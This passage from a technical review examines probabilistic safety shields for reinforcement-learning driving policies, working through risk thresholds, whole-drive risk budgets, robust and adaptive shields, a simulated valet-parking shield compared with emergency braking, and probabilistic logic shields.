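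The absolute and relative tests differ most in dangerous situations. If the safest action has only a 0.5 chance of staying safe, an absolute test with a cut-off of 0.6 blocks every action, so the designers need a fallback, such as allowing only the safest actions. The relative test always allows at least the safest action, but it also allows riskier actions as the situation gets worse. When the best chance is 0.5, its cut-off falls to 0.3.

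The relative test stops working when no command can prevent a collision. Suppose the lorry pulls out when the car is 24.5 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s. Every command leads to a collision in the model, so the best chance of avoiding one is 0, the cut-off is 0 and even full throttle passes. An absolute test with a fallback does no better, because all commands are equally safe. A real car should brake to soften the impact, but the specification treats all collisions alike.

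Some shields compare risks instead of chances of staying safe. Heck and colleagues describe a version that allows an action only if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest risk available. When some action carries no risk, any multiple of the lowest risk is zero, so this shield blocks every risky action. In front of the crossing, it would allow only braking, like the deterministic shield. The same thing happened in all of Heck and colleagues' test environments, whatever multiple they chose. It is therefore hard to judge how cautious a shield is from its threshold without knowing which quantities the shield compares.

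### How a car can pass every test and still crash

Suppose a car is waiting at a blind junction. It can stay where it is, which is safe, or edge out to look. Edging out leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the car to where it started.

The best chance of staying safe is 1, because the car can stay put forever. If it edges out once and then stays put, its chance of staying safe is 0.9. Relative and absolute tests with λ = 0.9 therefore both allow edging out. If the car doesn't crash, it returns to the same state, where the shield makes the same calculation and allows it to edge out again.

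A policy that always edges out avoids a crash for n attempts with probability 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% for ten attempts and 0.5% for fifty. The probability approaches zero as the attempts continue, so the car will eventually crash even though every action passed the test. The same calculation gives the 34% risk over four steps in the example of Könighofer and colleagues, where the limit was 10%.

A higher threshold only slows the build-up of crash risk over repeated attempts. With λ = 0.999, the shield would block edging out at this junction, but at a junction where edging out causes a crash with probability 0.001, the shield would allow it every time. After a thousand attempts, the car would have only a 37% chance of having avoided a crash.

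The shield doesn't track the risks the car has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues, like most others who build shields on these tests, accept this because a shield without memory is simple and fast. In work published in 2026, researchers look for ways to limit the risk of the whole drive and to build a shield without knowing the exact probabilities.

### Limiting the risk of the whole drive

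Heck and colleagues define a shield as safe if, for every policy, the chance of ever reaching a bad state stays within a fixed limit. A milder version of an example from their proof shows why any such shield must interfere with at least one safe policy.

A car has to take one of two roads, each with probability one half. On either road, the policy can drive carefully, at no risk, or recklessly, with a 10% probability of crashing. The crash probability for the whole drive must not exceed 5%. A policy that is reckless on only one road, whichever it is, has a risk of 5%, so it is safe. A policy that is reckless on both roads has a risk of 10%, so it is unsafe.

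When the policy chooses to drive recklessly on the left road, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right road. Allowing reckless driving on both roads can bring the total risk to 10%, but blocking it on either road interferes with one of the two safe policies.

A shield therefore has to assume something about how the policy would act on the road the car didn't take. An optimistic shield assumes the policy would add no extra risk there. It sums the extra risk the policy has taken so far, weighting each risk by how likely the car was to reach that situation, and intervenes when the sum exceeds the limit. In the example, recklessness on one road adds half of 10%, which is just within the limit, so the shield allows it on either road and the total can reach 10%. A pessimistic shield assumes the policy would be reckless on the other road, so it blocks recklessness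 on both. This keeps the total risk within the limit but is stricter than necessary.

Heck and colleagues' third method builds a shield between these extremes from a log of past decisions:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next decision from the log, together with everything that led up to it.
3. Calculate the highest total risk that any policy could cause if the shield also allowed this decision.
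4. Add the decision if that risk is within the limit, and skip it otherwise. Then return to step 2.

If a reckless drive on the left road comes first in the log, the shield accepts it, because the highest possible risk is now 5%. It then rejects reckless driving on the right road. If the right road came first, the shield would accept reckless driving there and reject it on the left. As the log grows, the shield approaches one that can't allow any more actions without breaking the limit.

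The shield can also collect its log while the car is driving, but it may only update between drives. If it updated during a drive, it would allow reckless actions on whichever road the car was on, and the total risk would be 10% again.

The guarantee holds for every policy and for the whole drive. It requires full knowledge of the MDP, including all its probabilities, and a starting state from which at least one policy can stay within the limit.

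Heck and colleagues tested their shields in small environments without cars. In one of them, a drone delivers goods on a grid of 13 by 8 fields and can crash into obstacles or other drones. The table shows the results for a policy that ignores safety, with a limit of 20% on the total risk:

| Shield | Total risk | Share of the policy's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Local test limiting the extra risk per action | 24.0% | 100% |
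| Safest actions only | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built between drives | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The local test had no effect, while the shield that allowed only the safest actions blocked four out of five choices. The shield built from a log used almost exactly the permitted risk and allowed three times as many choices as the strictest one. Without memory, it lost most of this advantage because its decisions no longer depended on how the drone had reached its position.

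The results were less favourable for a policy that moved at random on the same grid. The shield built from a log allowed 72.2% of the policy's choices, no more than the strictest shield did. The local test allowed 83.9% and kept the risk at 5.2%, well within the limit. The log of past decisions probably helped so little because random flights rarely repeat the same history. The version without memory, which applies each decision to every visit to the same state, allowed 81.2%.

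The shield is fast enough. In the slowest case, it answered about 700 queries per second, and the cars in the CARLA experiments needed only two per second. Model size may still be an obstacle. The largest model in these tests had 87,000 states, while the model of two cars at an intersection had about 1.15 million.

### Giving the policy a budget of risk

A year earlier, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had limited the total risk in a different way. Their shield gives the car a risk budget at the start of the drive, and the policy has to decide in advance how to spend it. Whenever it chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each state that could come next. The shield enforces two rules:

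- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the present budget.
- No state may receive a budget below the lowest risk attainable from there. For an unsafe state this is 1.

Suppose the car at the blind junction starts with a budget of 0.2. Edging out leads to a crash with probability 0.1, and a crash requires a budget of 1, so this uses 0.1. The remaining 0.1 goes to the case without a crash, which has probability 0.9, so the car can continue with a budget of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. This is enough to edge out once more, but the budget then falls to about 0.012 and the shield blocks a third attempt. The total risk of two attempts is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, just within the original budget of 20%.

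The average budget can't rise above its starting value, and every drive that ends in a crash has a final budget of 1. The share of drives that end in a crash therefore can't exceed the starting budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that the best policy behind this shield earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy without it. This is compatible with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues because the two kinds of shield receive different information. At the fork, the policy now has to specify beforehand how it divides its 5% between the left and right roads. If it assigns 10% to the left road and nothing to the right, the shield allows recklessness only on the left. Because the policy has to learn how to make this division, nobody can simply attach this shield to a finished driving policy, as they could with a post-shield.

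### When the probabilities are uncertain

The budget calculation assumes that edging out leads to a crash with probability 0.1, but in practice this number has to be estimated. If the true value is 0.15, two attempts carry a crash risk of 28% instead of 19%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval. The intervals come from trying each action in each state many times in a simulator and counting the results. If edging out leads to 10 crashes in 100 attempts, a standard statistical method puts the true probability between 4.9% and 17.6%, with 95% confidence. A model with many probabilities needs wider intervals, so that all of them are likely to contain the true values at once.

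The rule for budgets now has to hold for every combination of probabilities that the intervals allow. At the junction, the shield therefore uses the upper end of the interval, 17.6%. The first attempt reduces the budget from 0.2 to about 0.03, so the shield blocks the second. It allows two attempts again once further trials have brought the upper end below about 10.5%.

The resulting guarantee might be that, with 95% confidence, any policy that obeys the shield has a total risk of at most 20% over a drive. The 95% is how likely the intervals are to contain the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the shield reduces the policy's reward by less and less as the number of trials grows.

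The method needs a finite model of everything that matters for safety and a simulator that can start from any state in that model. The designers must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Otherwise, no number of trials could rule out a rare event that hasn't happened yet.

The experiments used three simple environments, including Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 trials for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required level of safety. Ordinary shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often fell short of it with small or moderate numbers of trials, although their policies frequently earned more reward. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield could be built.

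Each of these safety measurements uses 15 test episodes, repeated for three training runs, which is too few to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for the robust shield than these tests are.

### Learning the model while driving

Not every developer has a simulator that can start from any state. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from a fixed set of recorded drives in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They also turn the counts into intervals, but with a simpler formula. If an action occurs N times in the data, the estimate can be wrong by up to

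η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

in either direction, except with probability δ. For 100 attempts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 13.6 percentage points, so an estimated risk of 10% could really be as high as 23.6%. To halve the margin, the developers need four times as much data.

Their shield then applies an absolute test to the worst case within the intervals. It ignores past risk, so its guarantee is local, like those of the older shields. In most of their experiments across four environments, the shield kept the learner from ending up with an unsafe policy, and it improved the reward, especially when data were scarce.

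The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts without data and improves while the policy is learning. After every 1,000 episodes, a program updates the intervals from everything the learner has experienced, and the model checker PRISM recalculates the worst-case chances of staying safe for the next 100 steps. The shield allows actions whose worst-case chance is at least 95%. If there are none, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. At first this fallback applies almost everywhere, because without data nearly every action could be dangerous.

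A cautious shield can keep blocking an action because too little is known about it, which prevents the learner from finding out more. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner ignore the shield and choose a random action in 5% of its steps. The method is meant for cases without a suitable simulator, but on a real road one command in twenty would bypass the shield, which is hard to accept.

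The adaptive shield has the weakest guarantee of the three. When it isn't using its fallback, each action it allows leaves the car a way to continue with at most a 5% risk over the next 100 steps, according to the estimated model. This guarantee doesn't limit the risk over a whole episode. The default method for computing the intervals doesn't guarantee their accuracy with a finite amount of data. The alternative method does, but it sometimes needed more data than the learner collected. The approach also assumes that the designers know every possible transition and that the probabilities never change.

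In a test with two aircraft, the final policy came too close to the other plane in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. Most of the time, no action met the threshold, so the shield used its fallback. The other plane moved at random, and the learner needed more data to predict it than to avoid the fixed obstacles in the other environments. Shields for driving may have the same problem, because other vehicles also move.

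Brorholt and colleagues also varied the number of steps that the shield looks ahead. In one environment, the learner chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other brings more reward but carries a risk of entering an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the learner take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly. With 100 steps or more, the learner took the safe road and no episodes ended badly. The shield would have blocked the dangerous road if it had found a risk of more than 5% within the first 75 steps, so most of the danger apparently lay near the end.

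A longer horizon can reduce the reward, however. In another environment, the learner collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. When the horizon grew from 6 to 200 steps, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

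## Does a probabilistic shield protect pedestrians in a simulated car park?

The probabilistic shields described so far guarded game characters, drones and aircraft in small artificial environments. Cano Córdoba built one for a car that parks itself among pedestrians and tested it in the Prescan simulator. In 20 scenarios, the car drove somewhat more gently with the shield than with automatic emergency braking (AEB). But he doesn't report how many collisions occurred, so the tests provide little direct evidence that the shield protects pedestrians.

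The shield was part of FOCETA, an EU-funded project on autonomous systems with learned components. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary, lists two applications, dosing anaesthetics and valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking bay. The summary mentions TEMPEST, the program that computes the shields, but contains no test results for them. Cano Córdoba's thesis is more detailed, but it draws on project reports that were unpublished when he wrote it, so readers couldn't consult them for details missing from the thesis.

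### A policy that ignores pedestrians

A planner first computes a path to the parking bay from a map of the car park's fixed obstacles. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then keeps the car on this path. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues, 2022) describes a path-following policy developed for the project. The policy's inputs include the car's speed, its distance from the path and the error in its heading, but nothing about pedestrians. Its reward is highest when the car stays on the path and steers smoothly. Such a policy would drive into anyone standing on the path, so the shield alone has to keep the car from hitting people.

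The shield can change only the throttle and brake. Cano Córdoba writes that the learned policy controls both the pedals and the steering, but in the version of Voogd and colleagues, the neural network only steers, and a conventional controller sets the acceleration. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) refers to that version when describing the valet-parking system. If Cano Córdoba used it too, every command that the shield replaced came from the conventional controller, and we can learn little from his tests about how a shield works with a learned policy.

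### A grid that moves with the car

The simulator gives positions relative to a fixed point in the car park, but the shield requires positions relative to the car, because a pedestrian 10 metres ahead poses the same danger in every aisle. Suppose the car is at (20, 10) and driving north, and a pedestrian is at (16.6, 21.3). Shifting and rotating the coordinates puts the car at (0, 0) and the pedestrian 11.3 metres ahead and 3.4 metres to the left.

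The next step replaces each distance x with a whole number X:

X = round(μ · x)

Cano Córdoba chose the multiplier μ = 1/2 for both distances and speeds, so each cell covers 2 metres or 2 m/s. The pedestrian's position becomes (6, 2), which stands for 12 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left.

The thesis also says that larger multipliers give a coarser grid, but under this formula they give a finer one. The statement would be correct if the multiplier were the size of a cell, which would make the cells half a metre wide, a quarter of the width the formula gives. A state combines the car's position and speed with two coordinates for the pedestrian, so there would be 4⁴ = 256 times as many states. The stated units agree with the formula, so the statement is probably a mistake.

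Cells of 2 m/s are very coarse for a car park. Esen and Liao limit the car to 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h. If the same limit applied in Cano Córdoba's tests, the shield could distinguish only two speeds within it, 0 and 2 m/s. It would have treated a car rolling at 0.9 m/s as stationary.

The model also assumes that the car keeps going straight, even when it is turning. A car that follows a bend with a radius of 6 metres at 2 m/s is almost 2.8 metres to the side of the straight line after three seconds. The shield corrects this error as the car turns by recalculating the positions at every step, but until then it may brake for someone outside the bend or respond late to someone inside it.

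### Probabilities from a digital twin

Cano Córdoba simulated the car's response to the pedals with a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a particular vehicle. The vehicle is the Simrod, a small electric car that Siemens uses for research. He could set the twin's speed and pedal command, run it for one time step and read off the new speed and position, but he couldn't see how it calculated them. The twin is also slow. Voogd and colleagues needed almost 12 hours for 100,000 training steps with their version of it, compared with 42 minutes for a simple car model.

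Running the twin for every possible speed and command was therefore impractical, so he sampled it:

1. Choose a few reference commands and reference speeds. Around each of them lies a range that extends halfway to its neighbours. For a half-throttle command of 0.5 with neighbours at 0.25 and 0.75, the range runs from 0.375 to 0.625.
2. For each pair of a reference command and a reference speed, draw N random combinations from the two ranges and run the twin once for each.
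3. Round each change in speed to the grid. The share of runs that give a particular change becomes its probability in the MDP.
4. Find the factor γ that best predicts the distance covered from the starting speed. If run k starts at speed u_k and covers Δx_k, this is the γ that minimises Σ (Δx_k − γu_k)². Multiply the car's speed by γ and round the result to get its movement on the grid.

In the example from the first section, braking from 4 m/s reduced the speed to 2 m/s with probability 0.8. Under this method, that would mean the car lost between 1 and 3 m/s in 80 of 100 runs.

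The probabilities come from varying the command and the starting speed within each range, so they reflect detail lost in rounding, but not wet ground or worn brakes. The distance has no such spread, because each pair of speed and command leads to a single movement on the grid. If γ is 0.45 seconds, a car at 4 m/s covers 1.8 metres, which rounds to one cell. At 2 m/s it covers 0.9 metres, which rounds to zero, so the modelled car doesn't move. Longer time steps would reduce this problem, but Cano Córdoba doesn't give their length.

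He checked the model with 7,700 runs, taking 100 samples for each combination of 7 pedal commands from −0.75 to 0.75 and 11 starting speeds from 0 to 10 m/s. The change in speed correlated strongly with the pedal command, and the distance correlated strongly with the starting speed. He concludes that the model's assumptions are valid.

This is a fairly weak test. A car that starts out faster covers more ground in a short time, so the second correlation was almost inevitable. A stronger test would compare the finished MDP with new runs of the twin over several steps, because the shield's probabilities depend on sequences of steps. A hundred samples can also miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a true probability of 1% fails to appear in 100 independent runs about 37% of the time, and the MDP then gives it a probability of zero.

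Some evidence suggests that the twin resembles the real Simrod. Voogd and colleagues trained a policy with the twin and then with recorded drives. It strayed from its path by an average of 26 cm in simulation and 35 cm in the real car. With a simpler vehicle model, the error was 17.5 cm in simulation but 49 cm in the real car. However, these results concern steering, while the shield depends on how the car accelerates and brakes.

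### Pedestrians who change direction at every step

The pedestrian model is much simpler. In earlier work on how much detail such a model needs, project researchers vom Dorff and Kneissl (2021) point out that the most sophisticated pedestrian models can be hard to certify, and that those based on machine learning can't be formally verified.

Cano Córdoba's model contains only the pedestrian's position. At each step, the program draws two speeds from a normal distribution centred on zero, one along the car's direction of travel and one at right angles to it. The pedestrian is therefore as likely to move forwards as backwards, and left as right. A larger standard deviation σ makes the movement faster and more erratic.

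The table adds two quantities that follow from σ, before any rounding to the grid:

| Pedestrian | σ | Average speed | Share of steps faster than 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | 1 m/s | 1.3 m/s | almost none |
| Adult | 2 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 4% |
| Child | 3 m/s | 3.8 m/s | 25% |

(The thesis gives the average speed as √2·σ, or 2.8 m/s for an adult. That is the root mean square, which is slightly higher than the ordinary average.)

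The shield is less cautious than the modelled adults' jogging pace might suggest, because they choose a new direction at every step and their movements partly cancel out. If a step lasts half a second, an adult's movement in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1 metre after one step and only √6, or about 2.4, metres after six. A real adult who walks steadily towards the car's lane at 1.4 m/s covers 4.2 metres in those three seconds. In the model, an adult has only about a 4% probability of moving at least that far in that direction.

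The model therefore overestimates how fast people move from moment to moment but underestimates how far they get when they keep walking the same way. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that his pedestrians have no inertia and argues that their low speeds make this less of a problem. The shield also receives updated positions at every step, so it does respond to someone approaching, but later than it would if the model included the person's direction. He writes that modelling pedestrians' speeds, or their behaviour in different situations, in more detail would make the model much more useful but also larger.

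The pedestrians don't react to the car, so the two models can be built separately and then combined. TEMPEST applies the relative test to the combined model and produces a table that lists a safe replacement for every unsafe command.

Cano Córdoba's thesis doesn't give the threshold λ, the number of steps k, or the distance at which a car and a pedestrian count as having collided, so readers can't tell how much risk the shield accepted or how far ahead it looked. A larger k isn't always better. Jansen and colleagues prefer to limit the number of steps, partly because an approximate model's errors build up over time.

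### One shield for each pedestrian

Cano Córdoba keeps the model small by giving each nearby pedestrian a separate shield that models only that person and the car. Each shield produces a list of allowed commands, and a command passes only if it is on every list. Pedestrians of the same type share one model, and people can enter or leave the area without any new computation.

The drawback is that the lists may have nothing in common. Suppose the car can either brake or accelerate, and λ is 0.95. One pedestrian is ahead of the car, and another is approaching from the side and would reach the car if it slowed down:

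| Command | Chance of avoiding the person ahead | Chance of avoiding the person at the side |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Accelerate | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The highest chance in each column is 0.99, so a command needs a chance of at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The first shield allows only braking and the second only accelerating, so no command passes both.

Cano Córdoba leaves the shield's behaviour undefined in such cases. He says they never occurred in his experiments, because at low speeds hard braking is usually safe wherever the pedestrians are. He also doesn't explain which replacement the car uses when the tables for two pedestrians give different ones.

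An earlier method avoids the first problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) also divides a scene into small cases, each with one other car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. The method rates each command by its lowest chance of success across the cases and compares that rating with an absolute threshold. If no command passes, the car takes the one with the highest rating. In the example, braking is rated 0.90 and accelerating 0.80, so the car brakes.

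Their cases also include some interactions that Cano Córdoba's model leaves out, such as another driver stopping for a pedestrian. This makes their model larger, with about 23 million states when the cells are 2 metres and 2 m/s.

Neither method takes into account that risks add up. Suppose ten pedestrians are near the car, and a command carries an independent 1% risk of hitting each of them. If each pedestrian's shield allows a risk of 1%, all ten shields allow the command, but the chance of hitting at least one person is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Relying on the worst case underestimates the total risk, because the chance of avoiding everyone cannot exceed the chance of avoiding the pedestrian most likely to be hit. Bouton and colleagues nevertheless warn that it could make a car too cautious in a crowd.

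Jansen and colleagues also analyse each moving opponent separately, but they combine the risks before the shield decides. For two independent risks p and q, the combined risk is

p + q − pq

In the example with two pedestrians, the combined risk is 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.001, or 10.9%, for braking and 20.8% for accelerating. The same method would show the 9.6% risk from ten pedestrians. It can still underestimate the danger, because each separate risk is calculated as if the car will later do whatever best avoids that one opponent, and a car can't brake for one person while accelerating away from another.

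### The test against emergency braking

Cano Córdoba tested the shield in a single Prescan scene with a fixed start and goal. He created 20 arrangements of pedestrians with random starting positions and velocities. The car drove for 20 seconds in each arrangement with only AEB, with only the shield, and with both. When both were triggered, AEB took priority.

Esen and Liao state that AEB in the project must brake fully, at 7 m/s² or more, when a pedestrian is within a set distance and the estimated time to a collision falls below a set limit. Braking at 7 m/s² stops the car from 2.8 m/s in 0.4 seconds and 56 centimetres, so AEB can wait until the last moment and then stop abruptly. The shield can brake earlier and only partially. In a sample drive that Cano Córdoba plots, it does this and slows the car more smoothly than AEB.

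The table gives his averages and standard deviations:

| Measure | Only AEB | Both | Only shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 ± 1.00 | 3.95 ± 0.86 | 4.07 ± 0.96 |
| Time with AEB active (%) | 19 ± 11 | 8 ± 8 | – |
| Brake use (0 to 1) | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.49 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.27 |
| Throttle use (0 to 1) | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 0.46 ± 0.24 | 0.40 ± 0.18 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 ± 4.9 | 14.2 ± 4.4 | 12.8 ± 5.2 |
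| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.49 ± 0.21 | 0.44 ± 0.18 | 0.36 ± 0.20 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 ± 0.80 | 0.93 ± 0.86 | 0.65 ± 0.65 |
| Time to collision (s) | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 4.4 ± 1.6 | 4.0 ± 2.0 |

Acceleration here includes braking, since he averaged its size without the sign.

### Did the shield prevent collisions?

Cano Córdoba left collisions out of the table, explaining that he designed the scenarios so that the car would hit someone unless a safety system acted. This suggests that both systems prevented every collision, but he doesn't report how many occurred. He also doesn't report any drives without a safety system, which would show how many of the randomly generated arrangements were dangerous. Even if no collisions occurred in the 20 drives with only the shield, the true collision rate in such scenarios could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

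The measures of safety in the table are inconclusive. The average distance to the pedestrian over 20 seconds can be large even if the car comes within centimetres of someone, so the smallest distance in each drive would be more informative. With only the shield, the car was on average 13 centimetres closer to pedestrians than with only AEB, and the time to collision was 0.2 seconds shorter. Both differences are tiny compared with the variation between drives.

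Bouton and colleagues did count collisions. They tested a learned policy for crossing or joining traffic at a T-junction, with and without the limits from their model checker. In 10,000 simulations, the policy had no collisions with the limits and some without them. In the busiest scenario, the limited policy was about as fast as the unlimited one and roughly twice as fast as a set of hand-written rules. However, their simulator was much simpler than Prescan, and its road users followed the same behavioural model that the checker had analysed.

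### Was the car gentler and more efficient?

There is better, but still modest, evidence that the shield made the car drive more gently. With only the shield, the car's average acceleration was 27% lower than with only AEB, and its average jerk, which passengers feel as jolts when it is high, was 35% lower. It also used the brake 26% less.

Cano Córdoba calls the reduction in jerk significant but reports no statistical test. If the drives are treated as independent, a rough calculation from the standard deviations puts the difference in acceleration at about 2 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. The ratio is about 1.5 for jerk and 1.3 for brake use, so only the acceleration result is close to the usual standard for significance. All three differences point in the same direction, but the measures are closely related, so they aren't three independent confirmations.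 Because he used the same 20 arrangements each time, comparing the drives pair by pair might give a clearer answer, but he doesn't publish the individual results.

Brake use is also hard to interpret as a measure of comfort. A car that waits with its brake pressed while someone walks past scores as badly as one that brakes sharply, even though passengers in the waiting car feel no deceleration. Acceleration and jerk are better measures.

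The results show almost no difference in efficiency between the shield and AEB. Every drive ended after 20 seconds, so Cano Córdoba used the average distance to the goal instead of travel time. This distance was 40 centimetres shorter with the shield than with AEB, while the standard deviations were about 5 metres.

Adding the shield to AEB reduced emergency braking from 19% of the time to 8%, or from 3.8 seconds per drive to 1.6. But the car used the brake more than with either system alone and stayed farthest from its goal. Cano Córdoba suggests that the combination may be too cautious. This matters in practice because a manufacturer would probably want to keep AEB as a backup.

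The comparison also can't show whether the shield's advantage over AEB came from its use of probabilities. AEB always brakes fully, so any system that can brake gently and a little earlier has an advantage in comfort. A deterministic shield or a control barrier function could also brake this way. To find out what the probabilities add, researchers would have to test one of these filters in the same 20 scenarios with the same pedal settings.

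## Can a shield handle noisy sensors and hidden pedestrians?

In Cano Córdoba's simulated car park, the simulator supplied the position of every pedestrian, so the shield only had to allow for where people might walk next. A real car also has to work out from camera or radar data whether anyone is there. A shape by the kerb may be a child or a bin, and a parked lorry can hide a pedestrian completely.

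### Uncertainty about what is there

The probabilities in an MDP describe what happens next from a state the car is supposed to know. Noisy sensors and blocked views make that state uncertain. Slowing down often reduces this uncertainty because the car gets a better view before it has to act. But even a perfect view doesn't reveal whether a person at the kerb is about to step out.

Rounding the detector's output is the simplest way to handle noisy sensors, but it can make a shield miss a real risk. If a detector gives a shape a 0.4 probability of being a pedestrian, and accelerating would hit a real pedestrian with probability 0.2, the risk of hitting a pedestrian is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. A shield that needs a definite state rounds 0.4 down to "no pedestrian", calculates zero risk and lets the car accelerate.

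A more thorough remedy is a partially observable MDP, in which the car keeps a probability for every state it might be in and updates these probabilities after each observation. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* that such planners often need powerful onboard computers. The methods below use smaller models.

### Reweighting the policy's choices

Probabilistic logic shields feed the sensors' probabilities into a few logical rules about what causes a crash. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) write these rules in ProbLog, a programming language for logical statements that hold with a given probability.

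In one example, a neural network estimates a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead of the car, 0.2 that there is one on the left and 0.5 that there is one on the right. The rules assign a crash probability of 0.9 to accelerating towards an obstacle and 0.4 to turning towards one. Accelerating therefore has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 probability of causing a crash and a 0.28 probability of being safe.

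The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each command by that command's chance of being safe. It then divides by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

π⁺(a) = π(a) · P(safe | a) / Σ π(b) · P(safe | b), summed over all commands b

| Command | Policy | Chance of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.169 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.236 |
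| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.169 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.155 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.270 |

The products add up to 0.592, which is also the unshielded policy's chance of making a safe choice. The shield raises this chance to 0.763. The car still accelerates almost a quarter of the time, which accounts for 17 of the remaining 23.7 percentage points of risk. A shield with a threshold of 0.9 would have blocked both accelerating and turning right.

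The shield lowers the risk and forbids a command only if it is certain to cause a crash. Yang and colleagues prove that, by the shield's own probabilities, the reweighted policy is never less safe than the original. The improvement equals the variance of the commands' probabilities of being safe divided by their average, both weighted by how often the original policy chooses each command. It is zero if all the commands are equally safe.

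The improvement can also be very small. If the policy accelerates with probability 0.99 and brakes with probability 0.01, the shielded policy still accelerates 96.5% of the time. The shield does little when the policy gives a dangerous command a probability near 1, so safety still depends heavily on what the policy learns.

### How the policy learns through the shield

A policy trained behind a post-shield may keep choosing unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them. The reweighting avoids this problem because it is a smooth formula, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the neural network would alter the shielded probabilities and adjust the network accordingly.

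Training has two aims. One is to increase the reward that the shielded policy earns. The other is to reduce a penalty:

L = −log P(safe)

P(safe) is the shielded policy's chance of making a safe choice. In the example, the penalty is −log 0.763, or about 0.27, and it falls to zero as the policy becomes completely safe. A factor α sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

The shield evaluates every command at every step, including those the car doesn't carry out, so the policy can learn that accelerating towards an obstacle is dangerous without crashing first. Yang and colleagues show that training leads to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect, but their proof doesn't cover noisy sensors.

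### Keeping a car off the grass

The driving experiments used a simplified version of Car Racing, a game in which a car follows a randomly generated track. The policy received an image and chose one of the five commands in the table above. Driving onto the grass counted as a violation. There were no other road users.

Three virtual sensors estimated whether there was grass ahead, on the left and on the right. The published rule counts a command as unsafe if there is grass on only one side and the car accelerates or turns towards it. It ignores the forward sensor, and it treats every command as safe when there is grass on both sides.

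Yang and colleagues compared their method with an unshielded policy and with a shield that rounds each sensor reading to 0 or 1 and rejects unsafe commands. They also tested a version of that shield that accepted any command in half of its steps. The table shows averages over five training runs with noisy sensors. Each track has its own scales for rewards and violations.

| Method | Smoother track: reward | Smoother track: violations | Curvier track: reward | Curvier track: violations |
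|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Rejecting shield | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Rejecting shield, ignored half the time | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Probabilistic logic shield | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

On both tracks, the policy with the probabilistic logic shield had about 70% fewer violations during training than the unshielded policy. This doesn't measure how safe the finished policy was.

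We can learn little about noise from this comparison. On the smoother track, the rejecting shield led to more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors (0.84). Yang and colleagues explain that the sensors don't capture the car's momentum. The rule has the same weakness as the next-step check in the lorry example, since a command can look safe when the car is already going too fast to stay on the track. The probabilistic logic shield did about as well with noisy sensors as with perfect ones, but the noisy sensors were more than 99% accurate.

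The penalty also contributed more than the reweighting. With noisy sensors, training with the penalty alone led to violations of 0.25 and 0.29 on the two tracks, compared with 0.42 and 0.39 for the reweighting alone. In the other test environments, which had no momentum, the reweighting alone usually did as well as the penalty alone or better.

Looking further ahead makes the shield safer but soon makes it too slow. In a version of Pac-Man, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.65, and looking three steps ahead reduced them to 0.57. With four steps, evaluating the rules took 27 seconds.

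### When the sensor probabilities are wrong

The proof that reweighting never makes a policy less safe relies on the shield's own probabilities. Suppose the obstacle ahead in the example is only a shadow, but there is a real obstacle on the right and none on the left. Accelerating is then safe, and turning right leads to a crash with probability 0.4. Without the shield, the policy turns right 20% of the time, so its crash risk is 8%. The shield moves probability away from accelerating, so the car turns right 27% of the time and the risk rises to 10.8%.

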